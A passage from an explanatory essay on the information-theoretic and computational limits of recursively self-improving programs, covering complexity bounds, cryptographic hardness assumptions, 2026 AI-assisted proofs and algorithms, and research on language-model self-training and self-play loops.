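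The LessWrong reply rejects the link between intelligence and complexity. A fairly short program can state an ideal rule for learning from evidence, along with a way to approximate it. A worse reasoner departs from this rule in many particular ways, which take extra bits to specify, so bad predictors can be almost arbitrarily complex. The reply accepts that the successor is no more complex than its predecessor, but denies that this makes it any worse. A commenter adds the example of predicting the path of a ball thrown on the Moon. A program that calculates a parabola from the ball's initial position, its velocity and the Moon's gravity is simpler and more accurate than one that stores a hundred points on the path and joins them with straight lines.

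Other commenters defended part of the argument. One agreed that a program cannot print another whose complexity exceeds its own by more than a constant, and cited Legg's theorem as a real link between complexity and the range of sequences a predictor can learn. Some thought Anton was assuming that the first program is the shortest one that predicts as well as it does. In that case, no better predictor can be shorter, because it would also predict at least as well as the first. Even then, the argument fails if the better predictor is longer by no more than the constant. Another commenter doubted that a program written by people would be the shortest of its kind.

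In *Complexity and Intelligence*, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky answers a related argument about the halting problem, the task of telling which programs eventually stop. A program that solves this problem for all programs of up to N bits needs roughly N bits of complexity itself. The argument is that a program should therefore raise its complexity by taking in outside data. Yudkowsky replies that not just any N bits will do: "Swallowing a bucket of random bits will increase your Kolmogorov complexity too."

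Yudkowsky also describes a program that simulates 10⁴⁴ organisms, makes them compete and prints the winner. The winner may be intricate, but its Kolmogorov complexity exceeds that of the tournament's rules by at most a constant. Similarly, a 400-bit program might simulate a universe containing a civilization with far better mathematicians than ours. A closed program with enough memory could run this simulation and read the mathematicians' books. Looking at the real sky would tell the program where it is, but would rarely teach it mathematics it could not learn from the simulation.

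Yudkowsky does accept a limit. He expects that a self-improving mind without sensory input could not solve Busy-Beaver(100), the problem of finding the longest time any 100-state Turing machine (a simple model of a computer) can run before stopping. He adds that a mind running on a laptop might face tighter limits in practice.

Yampolskiy's *On the Limits of Recursively Self-Improving AGI* gives an argument that does not mention complexity. Suppose a program cannot solve a problem, then rewrites itself and solves it. The rewriting could count as part of the solution, so the program could solve the problem all along, which contradicts the assumption. Yudkowsky compares such reasoning to concluding that Einstein's mother must have been a great physicist. Yampolskiy's point is true in a sense if time is unlimited, since the first program can do whatever its successors can by building them, but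 it is not true for a program that has to answer by a deadline.

### Computing once and storing the result

A small chess endgame shows how a program can gain under Mahoney's bound. White has a king and a rook, and Black has only a king. The three pieces can stand on 64 × 64 × 64 = 262,144 combinations of squares. Either side may be to move, so there are 524,288 positions, some of which are illegal. The question is how many moves White needs to force checkmate.

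The first program, P₁, has only the rules and may examine 1,000 positions per turn. Since White often has more than 15 possible moves and Black has several replies, P₁ can see only about two moves ahead. A forced win can take 16 moves. Between games, however, P₁ has no deadline, and it works backwards:

1. Mark every checkmate as zero moves from the end.
2. Mark every position from which White can move to a marked position.
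3. Mark every position in which Black can move but every move leads to a marked position.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until no new marks appear, recording how many White moves each position is from checkmate.

P₂ is P₁ with this table added. White never has more than 22 moves to choose from (14 with the rook and 8 with the king), so P₂ can find the fastest win with at most 22 lookups, which is well within the budget that was too small for P₁.

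At 5 bits per position, the table takes about 2.6 million bits. Yet it adds almost nothing to the program's Kolmogorov complexity, because the rules and the four steps are enough to recreate it. If they fit into 20,000 bits, so does a description of the whole table. The mutual information between the position and the result does not change either, because an unlimited observer could work out the result from the position alone. But the table does reduce the loss of a forecaster limited to 1,000 steps, to zero.

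Stored results can also reduce later computation. When a capture in a four-piece chess ending leaves three pieces, the program can look up the outcome in the table it already has instead of solving that ending again. Each added piece multiplies the number of placements by 64, so seven pieces have about 4.4 trillion, although writing the number seven takes only 3 bits. In principle, much the same short program could solve the whole game. But 32 pieces have about 6 × 10⁵⁷ placements, so the amount of computation required stops the program long before any limit on description length does.

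### Consequences and outside facts

The ceilings can be sorted by what a closed program is trying to find out.

| What the program seeks | Can more computation supply it? | What sets the limit |
|---|---|---|
| A computable consequence of what it holds, such as the best move in an endgame | Yes | Time and memory |
| An outside fact that its data determine, such as a message encrypted with RSA | Yes | Time and memory |
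| Consistent answers to all arithmetical statements of up to N bits | Not in general | What it already contains about an uncomputable sequence |
| An outside fact that its data leave open, such as a hidden coin toss | No | The mutual information between its data and the fact |

Description length sets no useful limit in the first two rows. The second row covers facts about the outside world that computation can still reach. A program with a large store of unread records may be able to learn a great deal about the world without making any new observations.

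Many outside facts are only partly determined by the data. Suppose a program estimates a bent coin's chance of heads from 100 tosses, 60 of which landed heads. The standard error is about 5 percentage points. Better statistical methods may help the program make full use of those tosses, but after that only more tosses will help. With 10,000 tosses, the error falls to about half a percentage point. If a later version of the program reported that precision from the original 100 tosses, it would be overconfident.

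The last row seriously limits a closed program, but a self-improving program need not be closed. Zenil, Uthamacumaran and Ozelim (2026), in *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators*, distinguish between working without people and working without evidence. A program could run its own experiments, read instruments and query databases without human help. Mahoney's bound would not apply to such a program, because its later versions would depend on its observations as well as on P₁ and n.

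### New proofs from old axioms

Mathematics provides the clearest real examples of the first row, because a proof depends on axioms, not measurements. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* announced a broad range of new results from an unreleased model. OpenAI published many of the proofs in a form the proof checker Lean can verify. The average result took about as much computing as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, the company's paid service. Later that month, Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) reported that human experts had worked through an AI proof of a weaker form of the Riemann hypothesis.

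The full hypothesis, which dates from 1859, followed in November. It limits how far the number of primes up to x can differ from a smooth formula. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, proved it with Claude. The proof ran to more than 250,000 pages, according to *Anthropic Mathematician Claims He's Solved the Riemann Hypothesis Using Claude* (Harrison Dupré, 2026), and Alpöge released millions of lines of Lean code with it. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the communities that maintain Lean and its mathematical library have verified it.

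The proof is useful to anyone who needs to estimate how many primes there are up to a given number. In 1976 Lowell Schoenfeld showed that, if the hypothesis is true, li(x) differs from the number of primes up to x by less than √x ln x / (8π) for all x ≥ 2,657. For x = 10⁴⁰, li(x) is about 1.1 × 10³⁸, and the error is below 3.7 × 10²⁰. Until November this bound depended on an unproved hypothesis. Now anyone can use it, although nobody has counted those primes or made any new observation of them.

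Mathematicians gained no information by the classical measures, because the axioms already implied the hypothesis. A program can search a list of all possible texts for the first proof that Lean would accept, so that proof's Kolmogorov complexity is at most the combined length of the checker, the axioms and the statement, plus a few lines for the search. Levin's limit also holds, since a library that now includes these proofs still contains little information about the full list of arithmetical truths.

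These results show that fixed axioms can keep yielding new results that people can use, and that modern AI systems can find some that mathematicians had failed to find for more than a century. But they did not come from a closed self-improving program, since the models had learned from a great deal of human mathematics and Alpöge worked with Claude on the Riemann proof.

Whether such gains help a program improve itself depends partly on how it can test them. Mowshowitz quotes Yudkowsky's view that the methods behind the Riemann proof should make AI very good at anything that can definitely be tested, including making better AI. Zenil and colleagues stress that generating candidate improvements has become easy, so checking them is now the bottleneck. In mathematics, a proof checker can do this without outside input. A program can also check by itself whether new code gives the same outputs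 as the old code on a set of test cases, and whether it runs faster. But to check whether a new version is better at forecasting the weather or treating patients, it needs records of what the weather did or how the patients fared, which computation cannot replace.

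## Do the ceilings return as limits of computational hardness?

A closed program can keep finding consequences of its axioms and stored data, but only those it has time to compute. So the ceiling may return as a limit on computation. If a program gains usable information by computing, the computation available to it limits how much it can gain, and some results may require more computation than any program could ever perform.

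By the inequality for computing budgets, r steps of processing can raise the V-information of a forecaster limited to s steps by at most

I_(s+r)(X→Y) − I_s(X→Y),

so how much a closed program can gain depends on how quickly V-information grows with the budget.

For some problems, usable information hardly grows until the computing budget is enormous. Suppose the data determine an 80-bit key but can be used only to check possible keys one at a time. Zenil's formula for search gives the average number of bits the checks reveal.

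| Keys checked | Share of all keys | Bits learned about the key |
|---|---|---|
| 2⁶⁰ | about one in a million | 0.00008 |
| 2⁷⁰ | about one in a thousand | 0.08 |
| 2⁷⁹ | half | 40.5 |
| 2⁸⁰ | all | 80 |

A machine that checks a billion keys per second would need about 37 years for the first row and 38 million years for the last. But these figures set a ceiling only if no faster method exists, and for most problems nobody can prove that.

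### What depends on one-way functions

Finzi and colleagues prove their main theorems about time-bounded entropy and epiplexity by assuming that one-way functions, one-way permutations or pseudorandom generators exist. If one-way functions do not exist, neither do the other two, and the theorems do not apply to anything.

Russell Impagliazzo and Leonid Levin showed in 1990 that efficient observers can continue the output of every efficient program with the right probabilities if and only if one-way functions do not exist, a result described in *On One-way Functions and Kolmogorov Complexity* (Liu and Pass, 2020). Suppose an efficient program M turns coin tosses into a string, and an observer sees the beginning of the string. The observer can continue it by picking at random a set of coin tosses that would have produced that beginning, then running M on them. Picking those coin tosses amounts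 to inverting M.

If one-way functions did not exist, an observer who had seen the first few hundred bits of a generator's output could predict nearly all of the remaining million. For any source that an efficient program can sample, apparent randomness would be close to true randomness. Strictly, the absence of one-way functions guarantees this only for infinitely many string lengths, not for all. Soltanalian's example would also fail, because an observer who had kept f(X) could recover X and answer the questions about it.

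The XOR example would still hold, since it depends only on what logistic regression can represent. Gaps between different polynomial budgets could also remain. Finzi and colleagues mention a scheme that Ralph Merkle published in 1978. One person posts a million puzzles, each of which takes a million steps to solve and contains a label and a secret key. A second person solves one puzzle and announces its label, so both know the key. An eavesdropper can't tell which puzzle has that label and has to solve about half a million of them, which takes half a trillion steps. If the puzzles have no shortcut, the eavesdropper's work grows as the square of everyone else's. Both amounts of work are polynomial, but the difference would matter a great deal for a real program.

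Finzi and colleagues also tested whether one direction of a computation is harder for a trained network than the other. They ran rule 30, a cellular automaton with noise-like output, for eight steps. A transformer reached the lowest possible loss when predicting the final row from the first, but not when predicting the first row from the last. They describe rule 30 as believed to be one-way. With the number of steps fixed at eight, however, a program can invert the rule in time proportional to the length of the row, by moving along the row and tracking every possible window of 16 cells. The experiment therefore demonstrates a limit of the trained network, but gives little evidence about what efficient algorithms in general can do.

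### The Liu–Pass theorem

The closest connection between hardness and information is a theorem about Kᵗ(x), the length of the shortest program that prints x within t steps. Liu and Pass proved that one-way functions exist if and only if Kᵗ is "mildly hard on average". Mildly hard means that, for some polynomial p, every efficient algorithm gets Kᵗ wrong on at least a fraction 1/p(n) of n-bit strings, once n is large enough. The theorem holds for every polynomial time limit that is at least slightly longer than n steps.

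The word "mildly" matters because a rough answer is easy to compute. Most strings have no program much shorter than themselves, so an algorithm can output the string's length, n, every time. For strings of 1,000 bits, that answer is within about 20 bits of the correct value for all but one string in a million. Liu and Pass show that an efficient algorithm that succeeded even slightly more often could be used to break every one-way function.

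One half of the proof builds a one-way function from the hardness of Kᵗ. The function f takes a number ℓ and a string of bits, runs the first ℓ bits as a program for t steps, and outputs ℓ and whatever the program printed. Running a program for t steps is easy, so f is easy to compute. If an efficient algorithm could invert f, we could find Kᵗ(z) by running that algorithm on the pairs (1, z), (2, z), (3, z) and so on. Kᵗ(z) would be the first ℓ for which it returns a program that prints z within t steps.

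The inverting algorithm may fail on some outputs, and a random z might be one of them, but this is unlikely. A string of complexity w has a program of w bits, and f picks that length and program with probability at least 2⁻ⁿ/n, up to a constant factor. So no string is much rarer among f's outputs than among random strings, and an algorithm that rarely fails on the outputs also rarely fails on random strings.

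The other half builds a pseudorandom generator from a one-way function. The generator's outputs have short, fast programs and random strings almost never do, so an algorithm that always computed Kᵗ correctly would tell them apart. But an algorithm that is only usually right could make all its mistakes on the generator's outputs, which are a tiny minority of strings. Liu and Pass therefore use a generator that adds only about log n bits to its seed and keeps almost all of the seed's entropy. Its outputs are common enough that an algorithm that was wrong about all of them would be wrong too often overall.

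The existence of encryption, digital signatures and pseudorandom generators depends on whether efficient programs can measure how far a string can be compressed. A self-improving program would face the same task if it tried to find how short its own code could get while still running fast. The theorem does not settle how hard that would be, because it averages over random strings, almost all of which have no pattern, whereas program code does. Nandakumar and colleagues list a related result about the classical rule that describing a pair takes as many bits as describing one element and then the other given the first. If one-way functions exist, the rule fails under a time limit.

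Monroe (2026), in *Hardness Conjectures as Information Constraints*, asks whether other hardness conjectures also amount to claims about missing information. One example is showing that no proof of up to n symbols in some theory leads to a contradiction. Checking every such proof works but takes exponentially long. Another way is to use the Busy Beaver value for k states, which is the longest that any k-state machine can run before stopping. If a k-state machine that searches for a contradiction has not stopped by then, it never will, so the theory is consistent. Monroe proves that a widely believed conjecture about proof systems is equivalent to the claim that every sound theory of a suitable type lacks short proofs of the consistency statements that large Busy Beaver values would supply. The conjecture is still unproved, but if it is true, a program that keeps its axioms fixed will have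 only very long proofs of some truths, and one more axiom would shorten them.

### Limits that mathematicians have proved

Some limits on computation have been proved without relying on unproven assumptions. In 1965 Juris Hartmanis and Richard Stearns proved the first time hierarchy theorem, which shows that enough extra time always makes more problems solvable. For example, some problems on inputs of length n can be solved in about n³ steps but not in n².

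The proof resembles Legg's construction of a sequence that defeats a given predictor. A program D receives the text of another program P, runs P on that text for up to n³ steps, and gives the opposite of P's answer. If P always finishes within n² steps, and its text is long enough for the n³ steps to cover the overhead of running one program inside another, then D and P give different answers on P's text. So no program that always finishes within n² steps can solve the problem that D solves.

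The theorem also implies that some problems need exponential time. In 1981 Aviezri Fraenkel and David Lichtenstein proved that chess on an n × n board is one of them. No polynomial-time program can determine the winner from every position, whether or not P equals NP.

The hierarchy theorem implies that a self-improving program with any fixed computing budget will be unable to solve some problems, but also that there is no budget beyond which more computing stops being useful.

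Mathematicians have also proved limits on black-box search, in which a program can learn about the candidates only by testing them. Suppose a design has 40 on-off switches, and exactly one of the roughly 1.1 trillion possible settings passes a test. A program needs about 550 billion tests on average to find it, whatever its search strategy. A quantum computer could reduce the number of tests to roughly the square root of the number of settings, about a million in this case, and mathematicians have proved that it cannot do better.

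This limit disappears if the test gives more information, such as how many switches are set correctly. The program could then flip the switches one at a time and keep each change that raises that number, which takes at most 41 tests. A program that improves itself can usually read its own code, so it rarely faces a true black box.

Two results from November 2026 add more specific limits. Aaronson (2026), in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, describes an OpenAI proof that multiplying two n × n matrices takes at least about n^(9/4) arithmetic steps, which matches the exponent of a method OpenAI found in October. Matrix multiplication accounts for most of the work of training a neural network, so this limits one way an AI system could speed up its own training. For matrices with 10,000 rows, the schoolbook method takes about 10¹² multiplications and n^(9/4) is 10⁹, so the greatest possible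 saving at that size is a factor of about 1,000, ignoring constant factors, which can be very large.

The other result concerns the permanent of a matrix, which is like the determinant but with every minus sign changed to a plus. For a 2 × 2 matrix with rows a, b and c, d, the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. Determinants are easy to compute even for large matrices, but Anthropic and OpenAI separately proved that permanents are not, at least for methods that only add and multiply. This settles the conjecture VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic relative of P ≠ NP.

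The proved lower bound is far below the number of steps that any known method takes. According to Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, Anthropic proved that the number of steps grows at least as fast as exp(c (log n)^(4/3)) for some constant c, while the best known methods take about 2ⁿ steps. If c were 1, the bound for a matrix with 1,000 rows would be only about half a million steps, which is fewer than the number of entries in the matrix.

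### P versus NP is still open

The most important limits still depend on assumptions. The computer scientist Lance Fortnow wrote in *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (Computational Complexity, 3 December 2026) that he believes P and NP differ but does not expect to see a proof in his lifetime. The Clay Mathematics Institute's *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (4 December 2026) discussed the announced proofs of the Riemann hypothesis and the Navier–Stokes problem but mentioned none for P versus NP.

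*117 Agents, 457 Checked Lemmas and No Answer Yet* (Maier, 2026) describes a public project that set AI agents to work on the P versus NP problem in late November. Within about twenty hours, Lean had checked 457 of their lemmas, but Maier judged that the answer was no closer. Three theorems explain some of the difficulty by ruling out whole families of proof methods. The oldest, from 1975, covers arguments like the one behind the time hierarchy theorem. That argument would still work if every program could consult the same extra source of answers. Some such sources would make P and NP equal and others would make them different, so no argument that works with all of them can settle the question.

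Aaronson is more optimistic than Fortnow. After the results on permanents and matrices, he wrote that a proof of P ≠ NP no longer felt far off. His confidence that P and NP differ had fallen from 97% to 95% in October and returned to 96% after the result on permanents.

The October dip followed the refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis. This hypothesis concerns 3-SAT, in which a program receives a list of conditions, each on three on-off switches, and has to find out whether some setting of the switches meets them all. Trying every setting of n switches takes 2ⁿ attempts. The hypothesis was that no algorithm could do much better, in the sense that the exponent would always grow in proportion to n. Novaknown's *Anthropic's AI-written ETH Proof Was Checked by Copies of the Same AI* (2026) reports that more than 800 papers had relied on it or on something stronger. On 26 October, OpenAI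 and Anthropic both announced that their models had found a faster algorithm, with a running time of

2^O(n log log n / √log n).

This is a striking result in theory, but the speedup grows very slowly with the number of switches. Leaving out constants and using logarithms to base 2, the exponent is still n at 65,536 switches and falls to half of n only at 2²⁵⁶. The algorithm is also far from polynomial, so P and NP could still differ. It doesn't by itself threaten ordinary encryption either. Searching for a 128-bit key can be expressed as a 3-SAT problem, but that problem typically has thousands of switches, so trying every key is faster.

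The table sets out what each kind of limit rests on and what it would mean for a self-improving program.

| Limit | What it rests on | Consequence for the program |
|---|---|---|
| Time hierarchy | Proof | For any budget, some problems need a larger one |
| Black-box search | Proof, if testing is the only source of information | The cost grows with the number of candidates or its square root |
| Matrix multiplication | Proof, leaving out constant factors | One kind of speed-up eventually runs out |
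| 3-SAT and thousands of equivalent problems | P ≠ NP, unproved | No efficient method handles every case |
| Inverting a one-way function | Existence of one-way functions, unproved | No efficient method handles typical cases |

Each row gives the resources a particular kind of problem requires, but none gives a point at which a program must stop improving. A proof of P ≠ NP would turn only the fourth row's limit from an assumption into a proven result, since it would not show that one-way functions exist. If P = NP and the algorithm for solving NP problems were fast, the last two limits would disappear. Fortnow would prefer that outcome, despite the damage to cryptography, because such an algorithm would help with problems like curing diseases.

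### Real sizes, typical cases and good approximations

There are good reasons to doubt that these limits impose much of a ceiling. One is that they describe how work grows with problem size, while a program faces problems of particular sizes. The theorem about n × n chess, for example, doesn't establish how much work the ordinary board requires, because that board is a single finite case. Conversely, Fortnow points out that even if P equaled NP, the algorithm could be too slow for anyone to use.

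Many of the limits also concern the worst case. 3-SAT is hard in this sense if every efficient method fails on some inputs. Engineers routinely solve large 3-SAT problems from checking chips and software, because those problems have structure that a good solver can exploit. Fortnow says P ≠ NP could be true even if such solvers and neural networks worked well on the problems people care about.

Often a program does not need an exact answer either. If each condition in a 3-SAT problem involves three different switches, a random setting meets seven eighths of the conditions on average, because only one of the eight ways to set a condition's three switches breaks it. But Johan Håstad proved that guaranteeing any fixed improvement on seven eighths is as hard as solving 3-SAT exactly, even when some setting meets every condition.

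Better hardware also moves the limits, though by very different amounts. Suppose a program can handle problems up to size 100, and its hardware then becomes 1,000 times faster.

| Steps for a problem of size n | Largest size before | Largest size after |
|---|---|---|
| n | 100 | 100,000 |
| n² | 100 | about 3,160 |
| n³ | 100 | 1,000 |
| 2ⁿ | 100 | about 110 |

The last row shows why cryptographic hardness is the best case for a real ceiling. Cryptographic hardness also avoids the other objections. A one-way function is, by definition, hard to invert on typical inputs, so finding an unusual weak case does not help much. Approximation does not help either in Soltanalian's example, where no efficient method beats a coin toss by more than a negligible amount. The problem is also out of reach at practical sizes, since a billion machines that each check a billion keys a second would take about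 five trillion years, on average, to find a 128-bit key. Finzi and colleagues' hidden-bit experiment shows the same growth on a small scale, since each extra hidden cell multiplied the training required.

After about 42 doublings of computing power, even this search would take only a year. But whoever chose the key could use 256 bits instead, with little extra computation, and the search would then need another 128 doublings to finish in a year.

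But the problems a program has to solve to improve itself, unlike those used in cryptography, were not chosen for being hard. The task of writing a faster compiler or a better training method may have many acceptable solutions, and the program can switch approaches if one fails. To derive a limit on capability from hardness, someone would have to show that reaching a certain level of ability requires solving typical cases of a hard problem, and nobody has yet derived such a limit.

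Hardness can even be useful to such a program. Liu and Pass recall that one-way functions exist exactly when an efficient program can produce hard problems together with their solutions. The familiar example is multiplying two large primes, which produces a factoring problem along with its solution. If one-way functions did not exist, any problems that an efficient program could generate with their solutions would be easy on average for some efficient solver.

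### Limits that moved in 2026

The Exponential Time Hypothesis was one of several assumed limits that moved in 2026. On 23 November, Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song published an algorithm for finding a minimum spanning tree, the cheapest set of links that connects every point in a network. The main ideas came from OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra model. The algorithm runs in time proportional to the size of the network and makes no random choices. Aaronson says the problem had been open for decades.

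The new method made little difference in practice. The best earlier method without random choices took about n α(n) steps, where α grows so slowly that it is at most 4 for any network that could exist. A method that used random choices was already as fast as the new one.

Like the spanning-tree algorithm, OpenAI's result on linear programming, released the next day, improved the running time for a problem that computers could already solve efficiently. Linear programming means choosing quantities, such as the output of each factory, to get the best total within fixed limits. Efficient methods have existed since 1979, but the number of arithmetic steps they take can grow with the number of digits in the data. The new method is "strongly polynomial", meaning the number of steps depends only on how many quantities and limits there are. Huiberts (2026), in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved!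 And strongly poly LP!*, counts finding such a method as one of the two big open problems in optimization.

The attack on HAWK weakened an actual hardness assumption. HAWK was a digital signature scheme designed to resist quantum computers, and it was a candidate for a US standard. It had survived two years of expert review. In July, *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (Anthropic, 2026) reported that the Claude Mythos Preview model, working with one researcher, had found an attack that effectively halves the scheme's key strength. Key strength is measured in bits, so halving a strength of 128 bits would cut an attack from 2¹²⁸ steps to 2⁶⁴. A million machines each taking a billion steps per second could finish 2⁶⁴ steps in about five hours. HAWK's designers withdrew it the day after the report, according to Ivezic.

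These results affect any ceiling calculated from today's best algorithms, although none of them settled P versus NP or showed that one-way functions do not exist. The best known method gives only an upper limit on the computation a problem requires, and a program can use part of its computing budget to search for a more efficient method. The search that found the attack on HAWK took 60 hours and cost about $100,000 in computing.

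## What do self-training and self-play loops show?

A program can use part of its available computation to improve itself, and researchers have tried this with language models. In self-training, a model learns from its own answers. In self-play, it also sets the tasks or acts as its own opponent. Whether such a loop improves the model depends largely on how the generated material is processed before the model learns from it.

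### Training a model on its own output

In the simplest loop, nothing happens in between. Suppose a model gives texts the probabilities Q, and a successor R trains on an unlimited supply of texts drawn from Q. Zenil and colleagues write the successor's average log-loss as

E[log₂ 1/R(X)] = H(Q) + KL divergence of Q from R,

where the average is over texts drawn from Q. The entropy H(Q) does not depend on R, and the divergence is zero when R equals Q and positive otherwise. The best possible successor is therefore an exact copy. If a model gives a coin a 75% chance of landing heads, perfect self-training leaves it at 75%, whether the coin is fair or has two heads.

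Real samples are finite, which makes the copy worse. In a sample of 100, an outcome with a probability of 1% is missing about 37% of the time. If the next model adopts the frequencies in the sample, that outcome can never come back. Zenil and colleagues measure diversity by V, the chance that two random draws from the model differ. With N samples per generation, each generation multiplies V by 1 − 1/N on average. A model with four equally likely outcomes starts at V = 0.75. After 100 generations of 100 samples each, the average is about 0.27, and eventually only one outcome remains. Neural networks do not copy frequencies exactly, so the formula describes one cause of decline but does not predict how fast a language model would deteriorate.

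Outside data can correct the model even if their share shrinks towards zero. Let a fraction αₜ of the training data in round t come from the true distribution and the rest from the current model. Leaving sampling error aside, each round multiplies the remaining error by 1 − αₜ. If no αₜ equals 1, the error tends to zero exactly when the sum α₀ + α₁ + α₂ + … is infinite. With shares of 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, 1% of the original error is left after 99 rounds, and it keeps falling towards zero. With shares of 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on, the sum is finite, and the error never falls below half its original size. Zenil and colleagues show that, with finite samples, the error still tends to zero if the sum is infinite and the sample size multiplied by αₜ grows without limit.

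A self-training loop can change a model's accuracy by selecting which of its answers to train on. Suppose a model solves a type of problem 30% of the time. Training on all its answers leaves its accuracy at 30%, but training only on answers that a checker accepts pushes it towards 100%. Some loops have no checker and instead take a vote among many of the model's answers. If 60% of the answers are right, the winning answer is nearly always right, and training on it helps. If 30% are right and the other 70% share one mistake, the mistake nearly always wins, and training on it makes the model repeat it more often.

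Starting ability seems to matter in practice. *On the Generalization Gap in Self-Evolving Language Model Reasoning* (2026) describes a loop that trained Google's Gemma 3 models on logic puzzles without access to correct answers. Accuracy barely changed for the model with 1 billion parameters, from 7.8% to 8.4%, but rose by 31% in relative terms for the one with 4 billion. According to the paper, the loop needs a starting accuracy of about 30%.

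### Outside signals or computation?

Li, Sun and Deng (2026), in *An Information-Theoretic Criterion for Efficient Data Synthesis*, trace the gains to signals from outside the loop. Let X stand for whatever determines the right answers, Zₜ for the model after t rounds, and S for an outside signal such as a checker's verdicts. The next model depends only on Zₜ, S and random numbers, so the data-processing inequality and the chain rule give

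I(X; Zₜ₊₁) ≤ I(X; Zₜ, S) = I(X; Zₜ) + I(X; S | Zₜ).

Without S, the last term is zero and no round can add information about X. With S, a round can add at most the information about X that S provides beyond what the model already has. Li and colleagues conclude that the signal must not drift along with the model, but it did in one of their own experiments. They trained a model to judge whether answers met a user's requirements, which it had to infer, and each version learned from the previous version's judgments. The answers stayed the same, but each version accepted fewer of them than the last, until the model rejected nearly all of them.

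Liu, Qi and colleagues (2026) give a different explanation, based on computation, in *Self-Play Only Evolves When Self-Synthetic Pipeline Ensures Learnable Information Gain*. In their account, setting a task, solving it and checking the solution each transform what the model's weights already contain. None of these steps adds Shannon information, but they can turn material that looked like noise to the model into data it can learn from.

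The chess program AlphaZero lets us distinguish between the two explanations. It reached superhuman play through self-play alone (*Hallucination Self-Play*, 2026). Its neural network suggests moves and estimates who will win. Before each move, a search uses the network to look ahead. Training then brings the network's suggestions closer to the moves favored by the search, and its estimates closer to the actual results.

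The outside-signal explanation cannot account for why AlphaZero kept getting stronger over millions of games. Here S would be the rules of chess and the results they produce, but the rules are a short, fixed program that AlphaZero had from the start. An observer with unlimited computing power who knew the rules could work out the best move in every position without seeing a game. This observer would learn nothing more about good play from the games, because they follow from the rules, AlphaZero's program and some random numbers. If Zₜ includes the whole program, I(X; S | Zₜ) is therefore zero. If Zₜ includes only the network's weights, the rules do add information, but every round uses the same rules, so all the rounds together can add no more bits than it takes to write the rules down, which is a few pages.

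Computation can explain the gain. The search examines many positions, so it often finds a better move than the network's first suggestion. Training stores that result in the network, so the next search starts from better suggestions. The rook endgame table gives the same kind of gain, but the network stores an approximation that also works for positions it wasn't trained on.

A proof checker such as Lean passes the same test. Its verdict depends only on a fixed program and the text of the proof, so an unlimited observer could predict every verdict, but a limited prover cannot. If the prover proves a certain theorem in one attempt out of 200, a batch of 1,000 attempts contains a correct proof more than 99% of the time. The checker finds that proof with little computation, and training the prover on it makes a single attempt more likely to succeed.

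The fixed rules still matter because they decide what counts as success. Zenil and colleagues do not regard chess self-play as a closed loop, since the rules stay the same whichever moves the network currently favours. "Outside" can therefore mean outside the model's own judgment or outside everything the program could ever compute. A signal that is outside in the first sense is enough to stop the loop from drifting, but it adds mutual information only if it is also outside in the second.

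| Signal | Could an unlimited observer with the same program and random numbers predict it? | Source of the gain |
|---|---|---|
| Result of a self-played chess game | Yes | Computation |
| A proof checker's verdict | Yes | Computation |
| A vote among the model's own answers | Yes | Computation, with no check on the majority |
| A laboratory measurement | Usually not | Outside information |
| A person's rating of an answer | Usually not | Outside information |

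Many loops that researchers call self-improvement mix these signals. *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (Yang, Xerri and colleagues, 2026) requires only that the loop run without continuous human supervision, so its definition allows teacher models and outside checkers. The language models in these loops also learn from large amounts of human text before the first round.

If computation is the source of the gain, a loop could in principle keep improving from fixed rules. Chen and Li (2026), in *A Theoretical Framework for Self-Play Theorem Proving Algorithms*, prove this for an idealized loop in which one model proposes theorems and another tries to prove them. They link two theorems if every prover of a given type would succeed on both about equally often, and the proposer moves at random along these links. They assume that every finite set of theorems has plenty of links leading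 out of it, and that a prover does well on theorems like those it trained on. Under these assumptions, the number of theorems the prover can prove grows exponentially with the number of rounds. If that number grew by 10% per round, it would increase about 117-fold in 50 rounds.

The exponential growth depends heavily on the assumptions, which guarantee that slightly unfamiliar theorems are always within reach. Chen and Li also point out that the count can include many shallow variations, such as ever more complicated arithmetic problems. Exponential growth per round doesn't imply exponential growth per hour of computing, since later rounds may take far more computing time than early ones.

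### How much is there to learn from self-made tasks?

Liu and colleagues measured whether self-play produces more learnable structure as it continues. Their loop uses three kinds of task about short Python programs:

- Deduction: given a program and an input, predict the output.
- Abduction: given a program and an output, find an input that produces it.
- Induction: given several inputs and their outputs, write the program.

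The researchers used prequential coding to estimate the tasks' epiplexity from how far a model's loss fell as it trained on them. In the first experiment, three models from Alibaba's Qwen family set the tasks, and solvers with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters trained on them. Stronger task-setters produced tasks with higher epiplexity. Induction tasks had much higher epiplexity than the other two kinds, which makes sense because the solver has to find a whole program.

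As the solvers got bigger, the epiplexity first rose and then fell. Liu and colleagues think the largest solvers memorized the tasks instead of learning patterns. The largest solvers may instead have had less left to learn, because the solvers were already trained language models and the estimate counts only what they learned during the experiment.

In the second experiment, a 3-billion-parameter model set itself tasks and solved them over nine rounds. The table gives the estimated epiplexity of each round's tasks, in thousands of bits.

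| Round | Induction | Abduction | Deduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75.7 | 48.8 | 146.2 |
| 2 | 76.7 | 49.4 | 156.3 |
| 3 | 458.9 | 49.2 | 148.9 |
| 4 | 459.6 | 162.5 | 157.4 |
| 5 | 76.5 | 50.2 | 45.4 |
| 6 | 76.7 | 177.6 | 45.2 |
| 7 | 462.1 | 181.3 | 151.7 |
| 8 | 77.2 | 183.3 | 151.8 |
| 9 | 474.3 | 49.2 | 160.0 |

Epiplexity did not rise steadily for any kind of task. The solver's reward mostly did, rising from 0.147 to 0.941 on abduction, so a rising reward is not evidence that the tasks contain more to learn. Liu and colleagues say that the solver's ability declined and the tasks became repetitive.

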